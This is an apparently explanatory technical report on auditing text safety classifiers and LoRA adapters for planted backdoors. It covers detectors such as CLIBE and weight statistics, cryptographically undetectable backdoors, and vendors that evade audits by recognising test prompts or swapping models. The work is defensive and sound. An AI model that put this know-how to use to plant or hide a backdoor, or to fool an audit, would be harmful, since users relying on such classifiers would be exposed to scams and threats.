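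When Hughes and colleagues trained a model to call code "safe" if a trigger word was present, the word also made the model call other kinds of text safe. If this holds more widely, an auditor could find a trigger without test texts of the exact kind the attacker targeted.

#### Scanners designed for text generators

BAIT, a scanner published in 2025, requires more caution. It tries to reconstruct the output that the attacker wanted. That is valuable for a chatbot, which could produce any text, but the auditor of a two-label classifier would learn nothing about the trigger from it.

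Microsoft's *The Trigger in the Haystack* relies on extracting the poisoned examples that a model has memorised. That may be possible with a chat model used as a classifier, since it can still write other text. A BERT-type classifier outputs only scores, so it cannot repeat memorised text. Before using either tool, a buyer should try it on a classifier of the same kind that is known to be poisoned.

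### CLIBE: changing the weights instead of the text

Word searches work poorly on triggers such as style and syntax, because the triggered texts share no particular words. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by making small changes to the classifier's weights rather than to the texts.

The idea is that a backdoor leaves a mechanism in the model that can push any text towards the attacker's label. Normally only the trigger activates it, but a small change to the right weights may activate it too. A clean classifier has no such mechanism, so a change that gives a few texts the wrong label should affect other texts less consistently. The researchers proved a version of this claim for a very simple network with artificial data, and they rely on experiments for real classifiers.

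CLIBE tests every possible pair of an original label and a target label. For "harmful" and "harmless", it works like this:

1. The auditor collects up to 500 texts that the classifier confidently labels harmful.
2. An algorithm uses up to 80 of them to find a small change in one layer's weights that makes the classifier label them harmless. To prevent the change from simply memorising the 80 texts, the algorithm lets it affect only ten tokens in each.
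3. The auditor runs the altered classifier on the remaining texts and checks how uniformly the change affects them.

For the last step, the auditor subtracts the highest raw score of any other label from the raw score for "harmless", and sorts the results into bins 0.5 wide. If *p*ᵢ is the share of results in bin *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

The entropy is zero if all the results fall in one bin and about 3.0 if they are spread evenly over 20 bins. CLIBE raises an alarm if any pair of labels has an entropy below 2.0. In one comparison of two toxicity classifiers, the entropy was 1.11 for the poisoned one and 2.89 for the clean one.

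Zeng and colleagues tested the method on 960 clean and 1,080 poisoned classifiers based on BERT or its successor RoBERTa. The table gives the share of poisoned toxicity classifiers based on BERT that CLIBE and two trigger-search methods detected, with 40 classifiers in each row:

| Type of trigger | CLIBE | PICCOLO (trigger search) | DBS (trigger search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation written by an older language model | 90% | 20% | 15% |
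| Style, such as poetry | 95% | 15% | 0% |
| Sentence structure | 100% | 10% | 0% |

In each comparison, CLIBE flagged none of the 40 clean classifiers. The researchers chose the other methods' alarm thresholds to give the best results on the test models, so if anything the comparison favoured trigger search. The gap was sometimes narrower. On film reviews, DBS detected 35 of 40 BERT classifiers with the first type of trigger, and CLIBE detected all 40.

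CLIBE was weaker when the trigger worked on texts from only one category. It detected 58% of news classifiers with a sentence-structure trigger of this kind. It can also be combined with trigger search. Of 40 film-review classifiers with long trigger phrases, PICCOLO alone detected 28, and CLIBE detected 32 when it used the words PICCOLO had found.

The method is fast enough for a buyer to use. It takes a little over six minutes for a two-label BERT classifier on one consumer graphics card. But the auditor has to choose which layer to change and how large a change to allow, and the right settings differed even between BERT and RoBERTa. The researchers chose these settings using clean models. They extended the method to text generators with up to 1.3 billion parameters, but many current classifiers are larger, so a buyer would first have to find suitable settings for them.

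### A scan of 49 public models

Zeng and colleagues also ran CLIBE on 49 language models from Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads a month, and it flagged three. They then tested those three on texts containing the types of trigger CLIBE was designed for. Two of the models, with entropies of about 1.9, made few errors. These two could still have had some other kind of backdoor, but they are more likely to be false alarms, because CLIBE flagged about 3.4% of clean models in the main experiments. At that rate, it would flag one or two of 49 clean models.

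The third model, a BERT classifier for toxic comments, had an entropy of 1.1. It misclassified 96% of test texts that ended in a continuation generated by a language model. People had downloaded it more than 190,000 times in a month, as of April 2024.

The researchers established that this popular classifier fails on a particular kind of text, but they only hypothesize that someone planted the failure as a backdoor. Hugging Face thanked them for reporting the model and suggested discussing it on the company's forum. Stronger evidence of tampering could come from the training data or from the person who trained the model. A company choosing a classifier would not need that evidence to reject this one, because generated text is common and the classifier has a 96% error rate on it.

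### Statistics of an adapter's weights

The detector in *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, like Lelle's, needs only the adapter file. It is based on the idea that a backdoor is a simple rule and should therefore leave a simpler pattern in the weights than ordinary learning does.

The method adds up an adapter's changes to the four attention matrices in one layer. It then splits the total into separate patterns of change, each with a strength called a singular value. If the singular values are σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest, the share belonging to the strongest pattern is

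*E* = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ).

An adapter with singular values of 4, 3 and 3 would have an *E* of 0.4, while one with values of 8, 1 and 1 would have an *E* of 0.8 and look more suspicious because one pattern dominates. The method also measures the size of the change, the largest singular value, how evenly the singular values are spread, and kurtosis, which is high when a few entries of the matrix are extreme. Kurtosis and *E* together account for about 80% of the weight in the final score.

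None of these numbers means much alone. The method expresses each one as a distance from the average of known clean adapters:

*z* = (adapter's value − average of clean adapters) / standard deviation of clean adapters.

The researchers trained 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for Llama 3.2 3B to set up and calibrate the detector. They then tested it on another 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters. It correctly classified 49 of the clean ones and 48 of the poisoned ones, an accuracy of 97%.

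One false alarm in 50 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 11%. Even if the true rate were 2%, a site that scanned 10,000 adapters, ten of them poisoned, would catch nine or ten and wrongly flag about 200. Both the site and a buyer with a single adapter could use a flag as a reason to do more tests.

The main difficulty is getting the clean adapters. If they differ from the vendor's adapter in ways unrelated to poisoning, or if some of them are poisoned, the distances will be misleading. All the adapters in the first test had the same rank and targeted the same layer. A later version of the paper reports perfect separation on held-out adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma, but each family needed its own calibration. The model family affected the statistics more than poisoning did. The layer also mattered. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the measurements separated clean from poisoned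 models, layer 21 scored 0.79 and layer 9 scored 0.07.

Lelle's alarm levels did not transfer between models either. It is unclear how well either version of the detector would work on classifiers. In at least some of the adapters, the backdoor made the model write a fixed word, which may leave a different trace from a backdoor that changes a label from "harmful" to "harmless".

### Attackers who know the method

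Most of these results assume that the attacker did not try to evade the detector. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that researchers had almost never tested the defences against attackers who knew how they worked. When they retested some of the defences on harder data and against stealthier attacks, the results were substantially worse. Their experiments used image classifiers, but Groundedness Drift shows the same weakness on text.

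CLIBE is an exception, because Zeng and colleagues tested it against three kinds of attacker who knew about it. In the first experiment, it still detected over 90% of backdoors triggered by generated text or style, and over 70% of those triggered by sentence structure. It detected at least 97% of backdoors in the other two. The results are encouraging, but the same people designed the defence and the attacks, and an attacker with a financial motive might try harder.

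If the messaging company has the weights, it could start by running trigger search on both the audited classifier and a reference model. CLIBE is worth adding if the classifier resembles BERT. Adapter statistics make sense only if the company can get several dozen clean adapters of the same kind. None of the experiments tested poisoning that makes a classifier fail on an ordinary subject such as deliveries, so the company would still need its tests by input class.

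| Method | Access required | What it can detect | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness Drift | Labels, written summaries and clean texts | Individual messages whose trigger changes the label but leaves the summary unrelated to the text | The attacker also poisons the explanations |
| Unsupported Groundedness | The same, plus exact quotations and up to 12 calls per message | Some triggered messages with convincing explanations | About half of the attacks still pass, and the poisoned model judges its own evidence |
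| Vocabulary scan | Labels and many queries | Single tokens that change many labels | Many other tokens may work as well as the trigger, and phrases are too numerous to scan |
| Gradient trigger search | Weights and a few clean texts per label | Short phrases that change many labels | It finds phrases nobody planted and misses triggers based on style |
| CLIBE | Weights, task-related texts and clean models for choosing settings | Backdoors triggered by style, sentence structure or generated text | Unproven on large classifiers, and its alarms need follow-up tests |
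| Adapter weight statistics | The adapter file and many known clean adapters, plus some poisoned ones for calibration | Adapters whose weight changes are unusually concentrated | Alarm levels don't transfer to other kinds of adapter |

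## Cases in which the audit cannot find the backdoor

A long enough trigger is almost impossible to find by guessing, however many texts the auditor is willing to try.

### Counting the possible triggers

Suppose the classifier has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the auditor adds each possible trigger to one harmful message that the classifier normally flags. At 1,000 messages a second, the search would take:

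| Possible trigger | Number of candidates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 50,000 | 50 seconds |
| Two tokens | 2.5 billion | 29 days |
| Three tokens | 125 trillion | About 4,000 years |
| A random code of 20 letters and digits | 7 × 10³⁵ | About 2 × 10²⁵ years |

One message per candidate isn't really enough, because an ordinary phrase sometimes changes a label too. With 20 messages for each pair of tokens, the search would take more than a year and a half instead of 29 days, and a vendor that charges per query would bill for 50 billion queries. Even at one message per candidate, a computer a million times faster would need a day or two to test the three-token phrases and 2 × 10¹⁹ years to test the codes.

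These figures assume that only the exact trigger works. Lelle's RFC backdoor also reacted to related phrases, so a battery could find it without the exact trigger. If a share *q* of candidate phrases activates the backdoor, the auditor needs to test about 3/*q* random candidates for a 95% chance of including one that works, by the rule of three. That is 3,000 phrases if one in 1,000 works and three billion if one in a billion does. The administrator phrase that outlier_gap missed was already too narrow a trigger for a battery of unrelated phrases to find.

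Testing more messages in each input class doesn't help if none of them contains the trigger. Random samples of real traffic are little better. If one message in ten million contains the trigger, a day of the messaging company's traffic (a million messages) has about a 10% chance of including one, and that message would add only one miss to about 50 ordinary ones. Side effects may not reveal the backdoor either, since Bowers and colleagues concluded that poisoning can reduce a safety classifier's ordinary robustness too little for testers to notice.

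### Undetectable backdoors

Methods that don't rely on guessing the trigger, such as gradient search, can sometimes find it. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no practical method can find certain backdoors if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any rejected application approved by changing it slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount. The bank can test the classifier's accuracy on as many applications as it likes without noticing the backdoor.

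Honest training produces a classifier *h*, while the dishonest trainer produces a classifier *h*′ and a key. With the key, the trainer can quickly change any input *x* into a similar input *x*′ that *h*′ labels differently. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish *h*′ from *h* noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An auditor with unlimited time could detect the backdoor by trying every key.

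One of the constructions uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody else can sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. The backdoored classifier checks each input for a valid signature and behaves exactly like the original unless it finds one, so an auditor would have to forge a signature to see any difference. A captured trigger doesn't help, because its signature is valid only for that message. If the messaging company blocked a signature it found in its logs, the attacker could sign another message.

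This construction works with any classifier, but it is guaranteed to be undetectable only to an auditor limited to query access. The signature check is not hidden in the weights, so someone who examined them might notice it, though even that person could not activate the backdoor. A different construction is undetectable even to an auditor who has the weights and the training data. Its trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm uses. To tell the result from an honestly trained classifier, the auditor would have to solve a mathematical problem believed to be hard enough to base encryption on.

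| | Signature backdoor | Random-number backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers it applies to | Any | Networks with one hidden layer and random weights in that layer |
| Access that does not reveal it | Queries | Queries, weights and training data |
| What a captured trigger gives away | Nothing that helps to make another | How to trigger the backdoor on any input |

Modern text classifiers have many layers, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the 2022 work left open whether a backdoor in a general model can be undetectable to someone with access to the weights. Later results have moved closer to real products, though mostly for images. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to ordinary pre-trained image classifiers. Three published detectors did little better than guessing on the backdoored models,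 but accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a buyer with a clean copy would probably notice. The proof also compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original with random noise added. A buyer who could get the original file would see at once that somebody had changed the model.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved a stronger result for networks with many layers: even an auditor with unlimited computing power would do only slightly better than guessing. But the network's first layer must consist of fixed random numbers, and the backdoor makes very different inputs produce almost the same output, which is not the same as labelling a threat "harmless". They also report a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions, which lets someone without the key find misleading inputs at least as powerful as those the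 key's owner can find. Another construction extends to language models, but it depends on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that Bogdanov and colleagues consider far from practical.

### Backdoors learned from poisoned examples

All of these backdoors require the attacker to control the weights or the random numbers. The 2022 theorem does not show that an attacker who can only add poisoned examples to the training data can produce an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues thought this was unlikely, because poisoned data tend to leave statistical traces.

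*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) goes further, arguing that a defender can learn the trigger rule from examples. Let *V* be the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger, and suppose the attacker's knowledge of *V* affects training only through the labels of the examples. If training on *m* examples produces a model whose backdoor follows *V*, the training procedure has learned *V* from those examples. A defender with *m* examples of their own, correctly marked as triggered or not, can learn *V* by running the same procedure. If the backdoor fails on a share ε₁ of triggered inputs and fires on a share ε₀ of others, the defender's copy of the rule is wrong on at most the larger of the two shares. An attacker therefore could not plant a rule this way if nobody could learn it from examples, as with a rule based on a secure signature.

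Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In an easy version, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was 512 or more. After training with 10,000 triggered sequences, the attacker's models recognised new triggers with a balanced accuracy of 86% to 94%, and the defender's with an accuracy of 85% to 93%. In a hard version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using a secret key. The attacker's models memorised most of their training examples, but both the attacker's and the defender's models did no better than chance on new sequences.

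The results in Kaneko's preprint are encouraging for a defender who has triggered examples, but an auditor normally has none, a limitation Kaneko acknowledges. Kaneko also tried to get examples with the trigger-search tool PICCOLO, using triggers made of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the text. The examples were good enough to reconstruct the rule for up to eight strings, but usually not for ten. The search was easier than a real audit because it started from the exact output the attacker wanted, and because the attacker had trained each model on 10,000 examples.

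The result is therefore most useful after an incident. If the messaging company's fraud reports include a few hundred scams that used a trigger to get past the classifier, the company could train a model to recognise other scams that use it. The proof applies to many poisoning attacks, but not to those in which the attacker also tailors the wording of the training texts to the secret rule.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

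A company may be able to recognise a trigger in use even if no auditor could have found it beforehand. The auditor has to search through all possible messages, while a monitor that runs alongside the classifier only has to judge the one the attacker has supplied. Similarly, anyone with the public key can recognise a valid digital signature, although only the owner of the secret key can produce one.

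Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, study this situation as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an original function *f*, which labels each input 0 or 1.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\*, which must label the trigger differently from *f* but may differ from *f* on at most a share ε of inputs.
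4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with a 50% chance, and has to decide which it is.

The defender sees the complete function, as a buyer with the weights would. Without the random draw, the attacker could make the two cases look the same. The attacker must also choose *f* before seeing the trigger. Suppose each function labels exactly one input 1 and the rest 0. An attacker who already knew the trigger could choose an *f* that labels only the trigger 1, and an *f*\* that labels only some other random input 1. In either case, the defender would receive a function with one input labeled 1, along with an unrelated random input, and could only guess which case it was.

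Under the rules of the game, the defender can use a kind of retraining. The defender trains a fresh function on a limited sample of random inputs labelled by the suspect function, then uses it to predict the label of the input that has just arrived. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's label.

The sample has to be small enough that it probably contains no input affected by the backdoor. If *f*\* differs from *f* on one input in 100,000, a sample of 20,000 has at most a 20% chance of containing an affected input. Most of the fresh functions will therefore learn the normal behaviour without the backdoor.

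How well this works depends on the VC dimension *d*, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. With unlimited computing power, the defender can win with a probability of at least

1 − 15*d*ε.

No defender can guarantee a win rate much above 1 − (*d* − 1)ε/2, unless that value is below the 50% achieved by guessing. If *d* is 100 and ε is one in 100,000, the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time. But a neural network's VC dimension *d* grows with its number of parameters. If *d* were a billion, the defender would be guaranteed to win 95% of the time only if the backdoor affected fewer than about one input in 300 billion.

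This retraining method can take far too long, so Christiano and colleagues also study defenders with limited computing power. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, then an efficient defence exists for that class. Some classes that cannot be learned efficiently also have an efficient defence.

Decision trees show how a defence can be faster than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions to label an input. If all inputs are equally likely, a backdoor that affects very few of them must come at the end of a long series of questions, so the defender can reject any input that takes unusually many questions to label. This takes no longer than running the tree once.

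If obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small computer circuits. The attacker can scramble the circuit so that the defender can't detect the change, even when examining an input that contains the trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to produce such a circuit, but a dishonest vendor could use other methods.

For the messaging company, the weakest assumption is that the trigger is random. A real attacker will choose a phrase that is easy to use, and the theorems give no guarantee against such a trigger. Methods that check messages as they arrive can still work in practice, as Groundedness Drift often did. However, an attacker can defeat Groundedness Drift by poisoning the explanations.

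### When the vendor defeats the audit

An audit can also fail because the vendor interferes with it. The table pairs three kinds of interference with a safeguard:

| What the vendor does | Safeguard | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Learns the tests and makes sure the classifier passes them | Private tests, which the company replaces after use | Triggers that the private tests don't contain |
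| Serves a different model during the audit | Unannounced tests through an ordinary account | A switch that affects only a few requests |
| Changes the model after the audit | A fixed file hash, or repeated tests of a hosted service | A backdoor already in the file, or changes between tests |

Most research on evading audits concerns fairness audits, or companies that secretly serve a cheaper language model than advertised, but a vendor hiding a poisoned classifier could use the same tactics. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that a provider can recognise prompts from public tests and send only those to the advertised model. *HateCheck* and similar public sets are therefore useful for finding honest mistakes, but a good result on them is weak evidence against a backdoor if the vendor is dishonest. Even private tests are easier to recognise if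 they arrive together. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that a platform can manipulate an audit more easily when it sees all the queries before answering any. The company should spread its tests over days or weeks and mix them with ordinary messages.

If the auditor can query the classifier only through a special audit account, the vendor can give that account altered answers that look normal. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor with a single interface cannot detect such manipulation if the altered answers meet the standard under test. The auditor needs a second source of answers for comparison. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes one way to do this, using verification queries whose answers the auditor already knows, so that the auditor can detect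 a change to any of them.

In the worked example, the classifier missed 62 of 200 harmful delivery messages. To lower the miss rate to a normal 5%, the vendor would have to alter 52 answers. Suppose the company had already sent 20 of the 200 messages, chosen at random, through its ordinary account and recorded the labels. If the vendor doesn't know which 20, the chance that it alters none of them is about 0.2%. The check is much weaker when the vendor needs to alter few answers. If it altered only two, it would go undetected 81% of the time, and if the audit never contained the trigger, it wouldn't need to alter any.

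A vendor could also use a different model for a small share of ordinary requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), which develops a test for such substitution in language models, treats this as the hard case because most responses remain genuine. Suppose a different model handles 1% of requests and gives a noticeably different score on 20% of texts. Each repeated text then has a 0.2% chance of revealing it. A daily test of 50 texts has about a 10% chance of finding at least one difference on any one day, and about a 95% chance over a month. But if the vendor recognises the 50 texts and returns stored scores for them, the company will see no difference however long it waits. Using new texts each time avoids this but leaves no earlier scores to compare. As a compromise, the company could resend a different random selection of last month's ordinary messages each day.

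These checks are much easier when the model returns scores. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the written output of language models from that of compressed copies, but accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. *KBF* (2026) notes that expensive test questions also limit how often a user can repeat an audit. Both problems are less serious for a text classifier that returns a score, because a few dozen short messages cost little and even a small change to the model usually changes some of the scores.

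A vendor can defeat a sound audit by changing the model afterwards. To resist manipulation, some proposed audit methods assume that the vendor won't do this. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) describes a framework in which a platform can never change an answer it has already given, a condition that vendors don't meet if they regularly update their classifiers.

A buyer with the weights can detect changes to them by checking the file's hash before each use. The check should also cover the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, and the program that runs the model, because changing either can alter labels without changing the weights. For a hosted service, Cai and colleagues suggest trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can prove which model they are running. These take less computing time than cryptographic proofs, but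 the vendor has to agree to use them. They prove only that the model is the one the auditor tested, so a backdoor that the audit missed would remain.

### Remedies that do not require detection

Even if a backdoor is impossible to find, the company can try to make it harmless. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

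Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. Instead of asking for *x* + *y* directly, the user picks a random number *u* and relies on the identity

*x* + *y* = (*x* + *u*) + (*y* − *u*).

The user asks the program for each of the two parts and then for their sum. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, like hours on a clock, so the parts are random and it doesn't matter whether *x* + *y* is a faulty input. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). The most common result over many values of *u* will almost certainly be right.

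This remedy has no known equivalent for text, because nobody knows how to split a message, such as a threat, into random messages whose labels add up to the correct one. The proofs cover cases in which the correct labels roughly follow certain simple mathematical functions, such as linear functions and shallow decision trees. The remedy is also useful only if it takes fewer resources than training a new model.

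Adding random noise to the input disrupts a trigger only if the trigger is small compared with the noise. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can plant a backdoor that survives it. For text, the nearest equivalent is probably rewording each message before classifying it. This might remove a secret phrase used as a trigger but would leave a trigger topic in place, and it can change the message's meaning.

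#### Retraining from a trusted base

Fine-tuning the vendor's classifier a little further on clean examples is the form of retraining that takes the least compute, but it does not reliably remove a backdoor. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can convert any neural network into a slightly larger one that gives the same outputs and that ordinary fine-tuning does not change. A buyer might notice that fine-tuning had no effect, but less extreme resistance is harder to spot. Choudhary and colleagues found that further fine-tuning weakened their backdoor much more in some image classifiers than in others.

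The company would be safer discarding the vendor's classifier and fine-tuning a trusted base model on its own data. This removes everything the vendor's fine-tuning added, detectable or not, but does not remove a backdoor in the base model. The main drawback is the labelling work. If two people each spend 30 seconds on every message, labelling 10,000 messages takes about 167 hours in total. The new classifier may also be less accurate than the vendor's and so miss more ordinary scams.

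The company could avoid most of this work by letting the vendor's classifier label the messages, much as the defender does in Christiano and colleagues' game. A secret phrase is unlikely to appear in a random sample of messages, so the new classifier should not learn to respond to it. But it would learn any failure on a common subject. If the vendor's classifier labels delivery scams harmless, the new one will be trained to do the same. People should therefore label at least the messages on subjects at the top of the company's list of threats.

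#### Controlling the training data

A company that trains its own classifier has to prevent its employees and suppliers from poisoning it. Bowers and colleagues recommend limiting access to the fine-tuning data. This costs little, but it doesn't stop the people who still have access, so a second person should also approve each change.

The company can also check every example instead of a random few. At ten seconds each, one person could read 33,000 examples in about 92 hours. A language model could do a first pass much faster and send people only the examples whose labels look wrong. Bowers and colleagues mention automated review of the whole dataset as a possible safeguard but did not test it. Such a review should catch an obvious threat labelled harmless, but it would be less reliable for borderline messages or for examples that do harm only in combination. Jagielski and colleagues proved,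 under certain assumptions, that no training algorithm can prevent subpopulation poisoning without outside knowledge of the correct labels, which this kind of review provides.

#### Adding an independent classifier

The most practical remedy for a company that wants to keep the vendor's product is to run a second classifier and block any message that either one flags. A trigger planted in the vendor's classifier should have no special effect on a model that someone else trained on other data. If the second model normally detects 93.5% of harmful messages, as gpt-oss-120b did in Waibl and colleagues' tests, the share of harmful messages containing the trigger that get through would fall from 100% to about 6.5%.

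Checking a thousand texts cost six cents in the same tests, so checking a million messages a day would cost about $60 a day. With a false alarm rate of 0.3%, the second classifier would also flag up to 3,000 harmless messages a day on top of the 9,990 that the vendor's classifier already flags. Both error rates could be higher on the company's own messages, so the company should measure them before relying on the two classifiers together.

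Blocking a message when either classifier flags it does not prevent planted false alarms. If the vendor's classifier flags every message that names a competitor, the company will still block those messages. The company could instead send messages on which the classifiers disagree to human reviewers, but there might be thousands each day. It could review only those about subjects that someone would have a reason to target.

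As with reference models, the two classifiers should share no training data or base model. A trigger worded as an instruction could also influence an unpoisoned general language model, because such models are trained to follow instructions. The company can test for this by adding instruction-like phrases to harmful messages and counting how many get past both classifiers.
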